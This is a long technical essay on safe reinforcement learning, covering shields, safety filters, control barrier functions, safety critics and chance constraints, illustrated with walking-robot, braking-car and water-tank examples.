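In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights, and that the agent knows one safe action in every state. Suppose the strain on the robot's legs is proportional to its speed, and its owner limits the strain to 0.6. Standing still causes no strain, so it is the known safe action. If she knows that strain rises by at most 1 for each metre per second, the robot can safely start at 0.6 metres per second. If it then learns from measurements that the increase is between 0.4 and 0.5, it can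 speed up to 1.2 metres per second.

At each step, Amani and colleagues' algorithm computes a set of actions whose estimated cost plus a margin is within the limit, then picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward. The set grows as the agent learns, and with high probability it never includes an unsafe action. The agent should also know each safe action's cost. If it doesn't, it has to repeat the action until it has estimated how far the cost is below the limit. For a gap of 0.1 and a million episodes, their formula requires about 22,000 to 88,000 repetitions.

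The method depends on a warning sign that the agent can measure before anything goes wrong. Strain rises gradually, so the robot can learn something about the strain of a fast walk from a slow one. A fall on ice gives no such warning, so even 50 safe walks are little evidence that the next will be safe.

The limit at every step is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the average cost of an action in a given state, not the cost on a particular occasion. The agent sees each cost with random noise added. If the cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of falling. A limit of 0.01 would allow any step with a 1% chance of a fall, even if the robot took a thousand such steps.

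Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found an error in Amani and colleagues' proof of the bound on lost reward. The error does not affect the argument that the agent's actions are safe. The proof borrowed a result from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent always chooses from the same set of actions. Here the set of allowed actions depends on the data, and two almost identical estimates of cost can allow very different actions, so the predicted future reward can jump.

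Roknilamouki and colleagues repair the proof for problems where the set of safe actions is star-convex, meaning that the agent can move gradually from its known safe action to any other safe action, with every action in between also safe. A robot that can walk at any speed up to its maximum meets this condition. A car joining a busy road may not, because it can wait for an oncoming car to pass or accelerate to get in ahead of it, but a speed in between would cause a collision. For some problems where the actions in between are unsafe, they give an algorithm that first tries random actions very close to the known safe one, then explores more widely once its estimates are stable. They prove that this algorithm also avoids all violations with high probability.

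### When a safe action leads to an unsafe state

Amani and colleagues assume that only actions, not states, can be unsafe. But in many real problems, an action that meets the limit can still make a later breach unavoidable. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) handle this in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* by working backwards from the end of the run. They count a state as safe at one step only if some action there stays within the limit and can lead only to states that are safe at the next step.

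Their agent needs to know more at the start. It needs a set of states and actions, called a safe subgraph, that it can stay within safely for a whole run. It also needs a list of every state that each action could lead to, though not the probabilities. If the list wrongly includes an unsafe state for a safe action, the agent may never try that action. If the list omits an unsafe state that an action can lead to, the agent may take the action and enter that state.

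Costs are again weighted sums of known features. As with the almost-sure limits, the agent may not take an action that has even a tiny chance of leading to an unsafe state, so the robot would never take the short route, however much it learned.

Other methods replace weighted sums with smoothness, the assumption that similar states have similar costs. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, does this for a rover exploring unknown terrain. The algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at an untried point from values nearby and estimates how far off the prediction might be. Suppose the slope changes by at most 1 degree per metre and the rover can handle slopes of up to 15 degrees. If the rover measures 10 degrees where it stands, everything within 5 metres is safe. It can drive to the edge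 of that area, measure again and extend the safe area.

SafeMDP assumes that the rover's moves always have the result it expects, which greatly simplifies the problem. The smoothness assumption also fails where it would be most useful, because the rover can't detect a cliff edge from the slope a metre away.

In 2023, Wachi and several co-authors proposed MASE, a framework that can work with different reinforcement learning algorithms and adds an estimate of how uncertain the agent is about each action's cost. If the agent can't confirm that any available action is safe, it makes an emergency stop, ends the episode and receives a penalty, which teaches it to avoid such situations. This works well if stopping is always safe, but an aircraft in flight can't stop the way a walking robot usually can.

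### Keeping a way back

Before adding a place to its safe area, SafeMDP also requires that the rover can get there and back through places already counted as safe. Without that rule, the rover could obey every limit on steepness and still drive down a gentle slope into a crater it can't get out of.

Moldovan and Abbeel's only safety requirement is that the agent has a way back with probability at least δ. Using its current beliefs about the environment, the agent looks for the policy that explores most among those that meet this requirement. Finding that policy exactly is intractable in general, so they search only a smaller set of policies that are certain to meet the requirement under those beliefs. As a result, the agent may miss some safe ways to explore.

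How much this protects the walking robot depends on what happens after a fall. If it can get up and walk home, it satisfies the requirement however often it falls. If a fall leaves it stuck until someone collects it, the short route has a 98% chance of a return. The robot may then always take that route if δ is 0.98, but only half the time if δ is 0.99, the same as under the limit of 0.01 expected falls. Requiring a way back protects against permanent mistakes, so an owner who also cares about dents needs a separate limit for those.

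Wachi and colleagues leave returnability out of their seven forms of constraint. It resembles the joint chance constraint, with any state the agent can't return from counted as unsafe, but the designer doesn't have to list these traps in advance. The agent works out which states are traps from its beliefs about where each action leads.

### Learning from records

An agent can avoid breaching its limits during training by learning from a fixed set of records, which is called offline reinforcement learning. This makes sense for a hospital that has years of treatment records and cannot try random doses on patients.

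When an agent learns from another agent's records, though, the other agent has already taken the risks. Suppose the robot's owner has records of 500 walks that an older robot took on the short route, with 10 falls. The estimated fall rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2%. If she plans for the higher rate, the new robot can take the short route on 31% of its walks, for a return of about 7.2. If the older robot had always taken the long route, she could learn nothing about the short one from its records, however many there were.

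In longer tasks, gaps in the records are harder to see. Careful drivers rarely skid, so their records contain little about how to recover from a skid. An agent that makes optimistic guesses about what is missing may choose a manoeuvre that no recorded driver tried. The usual remedy is to be pessimistic about anything the records don't cover, or to keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. Amani and Yang's 2022 algorithm takes the first approach, using pessimistic estimates both to decide which policies are safe and to choose the one with the highest reward among them.

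Deployment still carries some risk. The true fall rate may be above the owner's upper bound, and then the new robot will break its limit from the first day. Conditions may also have changed: if the older robot walked mainly in summer, its 2% fall rate may be far too low an estimate for January, and even a careful statistical analysis would not reveal that.

A policy that has stopped learning won't correct the error, so someone has to keep counting falls. If the owner expects 0.0062 falls per walk (31% of 2%) and the true winter rate on the short route is 10%, the robot will fall about 31 times in its first 1,000 walks instead of 6. She would notice well before the thousandth walk, but only after several falls. A cautious owner could instead use the records to set the upper bound that the robot started with in the table. She would let the robot take the short route less often than the records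 allow, and raise the share only as its own walks confirmed the rate.

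## How can unsafe actions be blocked with certainty, and what must be known first?

An agent that learns which actions are unsafe only by trying them can't be guaranteed to avoid them. To rule out safety violations from the start, the designer has to supply a model of how the machine moves and a component that uses the model to check each action before the machine carries it out. Researchers call this component a safety filter or a shield. The guarantee comes from the filter, so the agent can use almost any learning algorithm. Schoellig and colleagues list no safety guarantee for ordinary model-free reinforcement learning on its own.

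### Checking one step to protect the whole run

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the check as a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the filter approves action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The filter may approve an action only if every state that the action could lead to

- meets the safety specification, and
- has at least one approved action of its own.

A car heading for a wall shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the car picks a new acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s² every tenth of a second. From a speed of v it needs at least v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so at 10 m from the wall any speed up to 10 m/s is safe. At 12 m/s the car hasn't hit the wall yet, but it needs 14.4 m to stop, so no action can prevent a crash. The filter must therefore reject any action that would leave the car unable to stop in time.

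If the car is 10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 9.5 m/s, holding that speed for one step would leave it 9.05 m away. It would then need 9.025 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. Accelerating at 5 m/s² for that step would bring the car to 10 m/s with 9.025 m left. It would then need 10 m to stop, so the filter blocks the action.

This extends to the whole run by induction. The run starts in a state that has an approved action, and any approved action leads to a safe state that also has one, so the same argument applies at every step. (If the run has a fixed end, the last state only has to be safe.) The states with an approved action form a safe invariant set, a set of safe states from which some action always keeps the system inside the set. For the car, this set contains every state whose speed v and distance x satisfy v² ≤ 10x.

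The proof is short because it follows directly from the definition of φ. The hard part is building φ. The filter can reject a safe action, but it can never approve an unsafe one. A filter can meet this requirement and still be useless, for example if it only lets a car stand at the side of the road.

### What happens to a rejected action

At 10 m and 9.5 m/s, the filter approves accelerations from −5 up to about 0.13 m/s². Suppose the agent wants to accelerate at 5. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the possible responses into three groups:

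- **Action replacement** substitutes some other approved action, either a random one or the choice of a fail-safe controller. Here a fail-safe controller would brake at 5.
- **Action projection** substitutes the approved action closest to the proposal, which is 0.13.
- **Action masking** offers the agent only approved actions, so it can't choose 5 in the first place.

Projection takes the car right to the edge of the safe set, though it looks like the gentlest of these methods. From the next step until the car stops at the wall, full braking is the only approved action. One step of full braking at the start would have left the car almost a metre to spare. Rounding errors can also leave a projection with no solution at the edge, so the designer still needs a fail-safe controller. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises against projection unless the designer already has a suitable formulation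 of the problem.

Masking is easy if the agent has a short list of actions. The filter checks each one, sets the probability of the rejected ones to zero and scales up the rest. This takes one check per action, whereas replacement with a fail-safe controller needs only one. Masking is harder when actions vary continuously. The version the survey proposes requires the approved range to have the same centre as the full range. For the car this would leave −0.13 to 0.13, which rules out braking hard.

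### Four ways to build the check

For systems with a limited number of states, designers can derive a shield from written rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. The paper expresses these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at all times or in what order.

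An algorithm then combines the rules with the rough model of the tank into a game with 602 states. One player chooses how the water level changes, within the limits of the model, and the other chooses the valve setting. The algorithm finds every state from which the second player can keep to the rules forever, whatever the first player does. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in those states. For example, it never lets the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The agent still has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the designer doesn't know.

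Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could cause a breach in at least one environment that fits the model. Allowing more actions therefore requires a more detailed model, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of states. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the model only has to include the parts of the environment that matter for safety, which reduces the computation. For instance, the tank's shield needs no model of the heater.

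Control barrier functions suit machines that move continuously. The designer finds a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, h = x − v²/10, the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. The filter then requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −k h,

where k is a positive number that the designer picks. This lets h fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it is zero. Substituting the car's equations of motion gives a limit on its acceleration:

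a ≤ 5(kh/v − 1).

At 10 m and 9.5 m/s, h is 0.975 m. With k = 10 per second, the acceleration limit is about 0.13 m/s², as before. With k = 1, the car must brake at about 4.5 m/s² or harder, so a small k makes it slow down earlier.

The filter picks the action a that minimises (a − proposed action)² subject to this limit. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and computers can solve small ones many times a second. The constraint is linear only because the car's acceleration enters its equations of motion linearly, and the method requires that it does.

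Finding h is difficult, especially with moving obstacles. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) names two open problems for these filters, feasibility and deadlock. A filter is infeasible if no action available to the machine satisfies the condition, which can happen if the designer chose h without considering how hard the machine can brake. In a deadlock, the filter cancels every move towards the goal, so the machine stays safe but stands still.

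Reachability analysis calculates where the system could end up. The Hamilton-Jacobi version works backwards from the failures and treats disturbances as an opponent. It finds the largest safe set, but usually on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The car has only two, distance and speed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the practical limit at four dimensions, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at six.

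Another version works forwards. It encloses every state the system could reach by the next step in a simple shape, then checks whether the whole shape is inside the safe set. The computation required grows much more slowly with the number of dimensions. However, the shape usually includes some states the system can't reach, so the filter rejects some safe actions.

Predictive filters avoid computing the largest safe set in advance. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action, or one close to it, and ends in a state where the machine can stay safely forever, such as standing still. The machine carries out the first action and keeps the rest of the plan as a backup. If the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, the machine follows the old one. The induction works here because the stored plan provides a safe next action.

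The length of the plan limits what the machine can do. If the car has to be able to stop within one second, it can never go faster than 5 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall. The final state also has to be safe indefinitely. A car can safely stay stopped in front of a wall, but not on a railway crossing. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports no simple way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move.

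*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) presents ATACOM, a method that builds the constraints into the agent's actions, without a filter or a backup plan. It gives each constraint an extra variable that records how far the robot is from the limit, then redefines the agent's actions as motions that keep these variables consistent with the robot's position. If the equations of motion are right, any action the agent picks is safe. If there are disturbances, the proof guarantees only that constraint violations stay bounded in size, so the method is then approximately safe.

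### When the model is wrong

Suppose the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. At 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the filter classifies the car as safe and applies full braking. But the car now needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. This happens even though the proof is valid, because the proof assumes stronger brakes than the car has.

A guarantee therefore needs what *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a conformant model, one that covers every safety-relevant behavior of the real system. A conformant model can be imprecise. If a car's brakes deliver somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s², a model that allows for that whole range is conformant, but one that assumes exactly 5 m/s² could cause a crash when the brakes deliver less.

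The price of vagueness is caution, since the filter has to plan for the weakest brakes in the range:

| Weakest braking the model allows | Highest safe speed at 10 m |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10.0 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s |
| 3 m/s² (say, a wet road) | 7.7 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (say, ice) | 4.5 m/s |

Unless the car can reliably detect ice, a single filter for all weather must limit speed to 4.5 m/s even on dry days. The designer also needs bounds on the sensor errors. If the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² but the distance reading may be off by up to 0.5 m and the speed reading by up to 0.2 m/s, the limit on the measured speed drops from 8.9 to 8.5 m/s.

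To find out whether a model is conformant, the designer can check that it covers every braking test she has recorded, but even a thousand tests on dry roads don't show how the car brakes on wet ones. The car can also keep checking as it drives. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor compares each observed movement with the model's predictions. In our example, the monitor would detect that one step of full braking had reduced the speed by only 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5. At 10 m/s and 10 m from the wall, that would be too late to help, so the car would have to test its brakes while it still had plenty of room.

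Alshiekh and colleagues build this dependence into their game. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the shield wins. For example, once the tank's inflow exceeds 2 litres per second, the shield is no longer required to prevent an overflow. This is reasonable, since no shield can prepare for everything, but it means that the guarantee covers only the cases that the designer anticipated.

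Other people's behaviour is especially hard to bound. If a filter had to allow for any driver swerving at any moment, it would keep the car parked, and even then another car could hit it. Designers therefore often weaken the specification so that it doesn't count breaches that others cause and the machine can't avoid. A car with such a filter can still be in an accident that another driver causes.

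### Shields that allow some risk

Sometimes an honest model leaves too little that is certainly safe. A shield that allows no risk would never let the walking robot take the short route, because of the 2% chance of a fall. Researchers have therefore built probabilistic shields. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one with a horizon of H steps and a tolerance θ. The shield allows an action if

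highest achievable P(no unsafe state within H steps) ≥ 1 − θ,

where the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible.

But the agent may not behave as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the short route has two icy patches, each with a 2% chance of a fall and a safe detour, and θ is 0.02. At the first patch, the safest continuation goes around the second, so the total risk is 2% and the shield lets the robot cross. At the second patch, the risk ahead is again 2%, so the shield lets it cross again. A robot that crosses both has almost a 4% chance of falling. Step-by-step checks work for hard constraints because zero risk at every step means zero risk overall, but when θ is above zero, the risks allowed at each step can add up to more than θ.

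*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for this reason, standard probabilistic shields have no overall guarantee. It also proves that no shield can both keep every agent's probability of harm within a limit and leave alone every agent that already respects that limit.

The paper's counter-example can be restated with a robot. Each morning a coin flip determines whether the robot starts on the left path or the right one. Both paths have a shortcut on which the robot always falls, and the owner's limit is a 50% chance of a fall. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one of the paths meets the limit, but a robot that takes the shortcut on either path falls every day. When a robot on the left path heads for the shortcut, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right path. Blocking both shortcuts therefore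 interferes with robots that were within the limit, while blocking neither lets through robots that exceed it.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield is safe because it assumes the worst behaviour on the paths not taken, but in their tests it allowed no more than an ordinary shield. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best behaviour, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions but gives a weaker guarantee. The designer can also decide in advance where to allow risky actions, for example by allowing the shortcut on the left path only. The resulting shield is safe, and allowing anything more would break the limit. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually from records of what agents try to do, though a permissive shield can need very many records.

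All these shields still need the probabilities of harm, or at least upper bounds on them.

### How a filter changes learning

A filter may change the action that the agent proposes, so the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit. Suppose the agent proposes an acceleration of 5, the filter changes it to 0.13, and the car earns a reward. If the algorithm credits the 5, the agent may keep proposing it, which does no harm as long as the filter is in place. The algorithm could instead credit the 0.13, which is the action that earned the reward. But algorithms such as PPO assume that the actions they learn from came from the agent's current policy, and the 0.13 came from the filter.

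Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a shield that corrects the agent's choices has to stay on after training. An agent whose mistakes were always corrected may never have learned to avoid them, so its final policy may often propose unsafe actions.

Projection can also turn many different proposals into the same executed action, a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. At 10 m and 9.5 m/s, proposals of 1, 3 and 5 all become 0.13, so they bring the same reward and lead to the same next state. Suppose the best action here is to brake gently at 2. An agent that proposes 5 may try 4 and then 3, but it will see no difference and so have no reason to go lower. It discovers the better action only if random variation takes its proposal below 0.13. If the agent also controls the steering, it can still learn to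 steer, because proposals become indistinguishable only in the direction in which the filter corrects them.

How badly aliasing affects learning depends on where the designer puts the filter. She can treat it as part of the environment and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. The network that predicts future reward must then learn from data that all proposals above 0.13 are worth the same. Or she can make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal changes the executed action. For a blocked proposal of 5, that change is exactly zero, which gives the algorithm no information for updating the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same for both designs. Aliasing therefore affects whether and how fast the agent reaches that value. In their tests, it harmed learning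 more when the filter was part of the policy.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. With a penalty of 0.1 per m/s², proposals of 5, 3 and 1 m/s² lose about 0.49, 0.29 and 0.09, so the agent has an incentive to move towards the approved range. A flat penalty would discourage rejected proposals but penalise 1 and 5 equally. If the filter is part of the policy, designers often add a similar term to the policy's training loss.

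A penalty also changes the task. If the best safe behaviour is close to the edge of the safe set, an agent that varies its actions at random will sometimes cross the edge and be penalised. It may then learn to stay further from the edge than safety requires, and so receive less reward.

### Does a filter lower the best achievable return?

Oh and colleagues prove that blocking actions during training need not limit how good the agent can become, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. They consider problems in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero, and define a perfect filter as one that changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest safe invariant set.

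A safe policy never proposes an action that a perfect filter would change, so it earns the same return with the filter as without it. Whatever policy the agent learns behind the filter, the executed actions are always those of some safe policy. The returns that the agent can achieve behind the filter are therefore exactly the returns of the safe policies. If training ends within ε of the best return behind the filter, the executed policy's return is within ε of the best safe policy's.

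Learning algorithms also keep their convergence guarantees, because an environment with a fixed filter is still a Markov decision process. The theorem requires that every run start inside the safe set, that rewards be bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter change over time.

I think the result is correct but easy to overstate.

It compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, so the walking robot still earns 6 instead of 10 if its owner allows no falls. It also describes only where learning ends up, not how long it takes, and action aliasing can make learning slow.

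The assumption of a perfect filter matters most. If the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s² but the designer allows for only 4, the filter limits the car to 8.9 m/s at 10 m from the wall, when 10 m/s would be safe, and training cannot recover the lost speed. If the brakes deliver 4 and she assumes 5, the filter doesn't hold back learning, but the car can hit the wall. A perfect filter therefore requires her to know exactly what the brakes can do. Oh and colleagues could not compute one for their test problems, which have more than 40 dimensions, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. The version that relied on the network alone allowed some violations. The version that also simulated a fallback manoeuvre before each action allowed none, but it needed a simulator that matched the car's real behaviour and a car that is safe once it has stopped.

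## What can be promised when no reliable model exists?

The car's filter works because someone has measured its brakes. A designer who can't predict how her machine will move can't build such a filter, so the agent has to learn from data which actions are safe. Several methods that do this still aim for safety in every run or at every step. Each can promise it only under some condition, usually that something the agent has learned is accurate.

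### Spending a budget of harm

Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state and replaces the reward with a large penalty at every step after the agent exceeds the budget. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent without a Lagrange multiplier.

The robot that is allowed three stumbles per run incurs the penalty only on the fourth. But the limit holds "almost surely" only if the penalty is infinite. Suppose the penalty for a fourth stumble totals 1,000, and the robot has already stumbled three times when it reaches a shortcut that would add 1 to its return. It will take the shortcut if the chance of stumbling there is below 0.1%. A penalty of a million would lower that threshold to one in a million, but penalties that large make a neural network hard to train.

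The promise also requires the agent to have found the best policy for the changed reward, which is why it doesn't cover training.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, also track the remaining budget, but they work out which actions it allows. They count damage in whole units. The minimal budget k(s, a) is the smallest number of units that lets the agent take action a in state s and be certain of staying within budget, if it acts as carefully as possible afterwards. It satisfies

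k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of { D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) },

where D is 1 if that move can cause damage and 0 if it can't. The algorithm sets k to zero everywhere and applies the formula until nothing changes. If a route crosses two icy patches and the robot could stumble once on each, the route has a minimal budget of 2, however unlikely the stumbles are. A policy meets the limit exactly when it never takes an action whose k exceeds the remaining budget.

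The formula depends on which moves are possible and ignores how likely they are, so the agent only has to see each possible move once. If every possible move has a probability of at least μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ it is enough to try each action in each state N times, where

N ≥ (1/μ) log(2S²A/δ).

With 100 states, 4 actions and both μ and δ at 0.01, this comes to about 1,600 tries per state-action pair, or 640,000 in total. In a problem of the same size, nearly meeting an average limit took on the order of 400 million samples. Castellano and colleagues explain that detecting a transition is easier than estimating its probability.

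The method's weak point is that the designer has to know μ. If she assumes 0.01 but an action causes damage with probability 0.001, the agent has about a 20% chance of seeing no damage in 1,600 tries. The algorithm may then class the action as harmless, and the agent can repeat it without limit. The method also needs a sampler that can try every action in every state, including the damaging ones, so the guarantee covers only the resulting policy, not the sampling.

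In a small example from the same paper, going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. With an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always exactly 5. With a limit of 5 on the average, the best policy that ignores its past damage goes left with probability 5/6 each time and does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of runs.

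### Learning to predict danger

Counting possible moves is impractical for a robot that sees through a camera. The robot can instead use a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state later if the robot takes a given action now. If the estimated risk of a proposed action is above a threshold, the robot proposes another.

A critic is least reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried. Bharadhwaj et al. (2021) therefore train their safety critic to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) uses one policy to pursue reward and another to steer the agent back to safety when the critic's risk estimate is too high. Its critic is first trained on records of earlier failures, so it can roughly estimate the danger before the agent begins to explore.

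Those records must include falls, because a critic trained without any can't predict them. The agent's search for reward can also make the critic's errors matter more than their average size suggests. Suppose 100 risky actions each have a 5% chance of causing a fall, the threshold is 2%, and the critic wrongly scores only one of them below it. If that action yields a high reward, the agent will keep choosing it until the resulting falls correct the critic's estimate.

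The promise of both methods would hold if the critic never underestimated the risk and some action with risk below the threshold was always available. Nobody can confirm this for a neural network that is still learning. Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for either method, although Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive a bound on the chance of failure. This bound depends on how large the critic's errors are.

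### One safety layer, several labels

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues (2018) predicts the cost of the next step instead of the risk over a whole run. Before the agent starts learning its task, a network learns from records of random actions how each action changes the cost. It assumes that the change is proportional to the action:

predicted next cost = c(s) + g(s)·a,

where c(s) is the present cost and g(s) is the network's output. At every step, the layer replaces the proposed action with the closest one whose predicted cost is within the limit.

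Suppose the strain on the robot's legs is 0.5 and the limit is 0.6. If the network estimates that each m/s² of acceleration adds 0.05, the layer allows up to 2 m/s². If each m/s² actually adds 0.08, accelerating at 2 m/s² raises the strain to 0.66, which is over the limit.

Papers classify the safety layer differently. Wachi and colleagues list it under methods for constraints that must hold almost surely at each step, and mark it as safe during and after training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* places it among methods with probabilistic guarantees. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, mention it alongside methods that limit an average cost.

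Which survey is right depends on whether the learned cost model is accurate. If it is, and some action always meets the limit, then every action the layer lets through keeps the next cost within the limit from the start of training, which matches Wachi and colleagues' label. If the model has errors, some approved actions will breach the limit, and at best this will be rare. Even "probabilistic" seems too strong in that case, because the network comes with no bound on its error, so we can't state the probability of a breach.

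Even an accurate model of the next cost would not guarantee safety by itself. Unlike the filters in the last section, the layer doesn't check that a safe action will still exist later, so it could let the car speed towards the wall until it was too late to stop.

Notation causes part of the confusion. Wachi and colleagues' table uses the same letter for safety during training whether a method provides it with certainty, with high probability, or only if a learned model is right. Readers therefore can't tell from the letter which of the three a method offers.

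### Growing a safe region

A Gaussian process supplies the missing error bound because it estimates how wrong each of its predictions might be. SafeMDP uses one to map terrain for a rover whose movements are already known. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) use one to learn how a system moves.

The approach starts with a controller that works near a target state, such as a pole balanced upright, and a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that should fall at every step. If the function falls from every state where its value is below some level, the system can't leave that region.

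Suppose the starting controller can bring the pole back upright from any tilt of up to 5 degrees. For simplicity, this example ignores the pole's speed and uses only its tilt as the measure. At a tilt of 6 degrees, the model predicts that the next tilt will be between 5.2 and 5.8. The tilt shrinks even in the worst case, so if the same is true of every tilt between 5 and 6, the safe region grows to 6 degrees. At 9 degrees, the predicted range is 8.1 to 9.4, so the tilt might grow, and 9 degrees stays outside the region for now. Among the actions that keep it inside the region, the agent then takes the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The new measurement narrows the predictions nearby, and the region may grow again.

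The pole stays inside the region throughout learning with a probability that the designer chooses, provided that:

- the starting controller really does work near the target;
- the pole's motion is as smooth as the settings of the Gaussian process assume;
- the designer has bounded how much predictions can change between the states she checks.

In a simulated test, Berkenkamp and colleagues improved a neural network controller without the pole ever falling.

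The smoothness condition is the most worrying. The error estimates depend on the designer's settings as well as the data, so a patch of ice can make the model's predictions wrong while the estimated error stays small. The method also requires heavy computation because it checks states on a grid. This is manageable for a pole, whose state is an angle and a speed, but a humanoid robot's state has far too many dimensions.

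### Barriers that bound a probability

Wang and colleagues also learn a model of the system's movements, but they use neural networks and accept some risk. They look for a function B that

- is never negative,
- is at least 1 in every unsafe state,
- is at most η in every starting state, and
- never rises on average from one step to the next.

The chance of ever entering an unsafe state is then at most η. If we stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of B at the end is still at most η, because B starts at no more than η and never rises on average. B is at least 1 at the end of every unsafe run and is never negative, so the share of unsafe runs can't exceed η.

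For the walking robot, B can be the chance of a fall from the current state. B is 0.02 at the start of the short route, then rises to 1 if the robot falls on the ice or drops to 0 if it doesn't, so its average stays at 0.02.

The hard barriers in the last section need known equations. Here the algorithm learns a model from real runs, and trains the policy and B inside that model. The theorem therefore bounds the risk in the model. This bound carries over to the real system only as the number of real runs grows without limit, and only if those runs cover the whole state space and B meets the four conditions. In practice, training pushes B towards the conditions only on average over sampled states, so a rise in B in one place can cancel a fall in another. Wang and colleagues report that their learned barriers sometimes rise, and warn that the bound may not be valid during learning.

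A practical substitute for a finished policy is to measure the largest gap observed between real and simulated runs, enlarge the unsafe region by that amount, and train a new barrier. Tests on four simulated tasks used 500 random starts for each of five trained policies and compared the method with PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, both of which limit an expected cost.

| Task | Safe runs, soft barrier | Safe runs, PPO-Lag | Safe runs, FOCOPS | Soft barrier's lower bound |
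|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 100% | 89.3% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Landing a rocket | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 89.9% |
| Steering a drone | 100% | 100% | 91% | 93.2% |

The policies are impressive, but the bounds are of limited use. The policy for the pole on a cart completed 500 test runs without a failure. A policy that failed in more than 0.6% of runs would have less than a 5% chance of doing that, so the test runs alone support a claim of about 99.4% safety, while the barrier supports 86.6%. A designer who can run the finished policy 500 times should rely on the test results instead of the bound. The barrier is more valuable during training, when the algorithm can use it to find changes to the policy that would reduce the risk.

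The method also assumes that the system moves smoothly, without sudden contacts. It therefore does not cover walking robots, whose feet hit the ground at every step.

### Training on the chance of harm itself

A designer can also skip the check on each action and train the policy to meet a chance constraint directly. For this, the algorithm needs to know how a small change in the policy changes the probability of a safe run. Chen and colleagues derive a formula that needs no model. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and G is 1 when the whole run was safe and 0 otherwise, the slope of that probability is

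E[ G · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where the sum is over the steps of a run. After a safe run, the algorithm makes every action in it slightly more likely. After an unsafe run, it gets no safety signal at all.

This is a problem early in training. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, only about one run in 23,000 is safe throughout. Chen and colleagues therefore give a second version, which credits each action before the first breach with the estimated chance of staying safe afterwards. The algorithm can then learn from the early part of a run that later becomes unsafe. The estimate is in effect a safety critic and has the same weaknesses, although an error now distorts the training signal instead of allowing a dangerous action.

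A Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight on safety. Each safe run lowers λ by ηδ and each unsafe run raises it by η(1 − δ), where δ is the allowed chance of an unsafe run and η is a step size. With δ at 0.05, one unsafe run offsets 19 safe ones, so λ holds steady when one run in 20 is unsafe.

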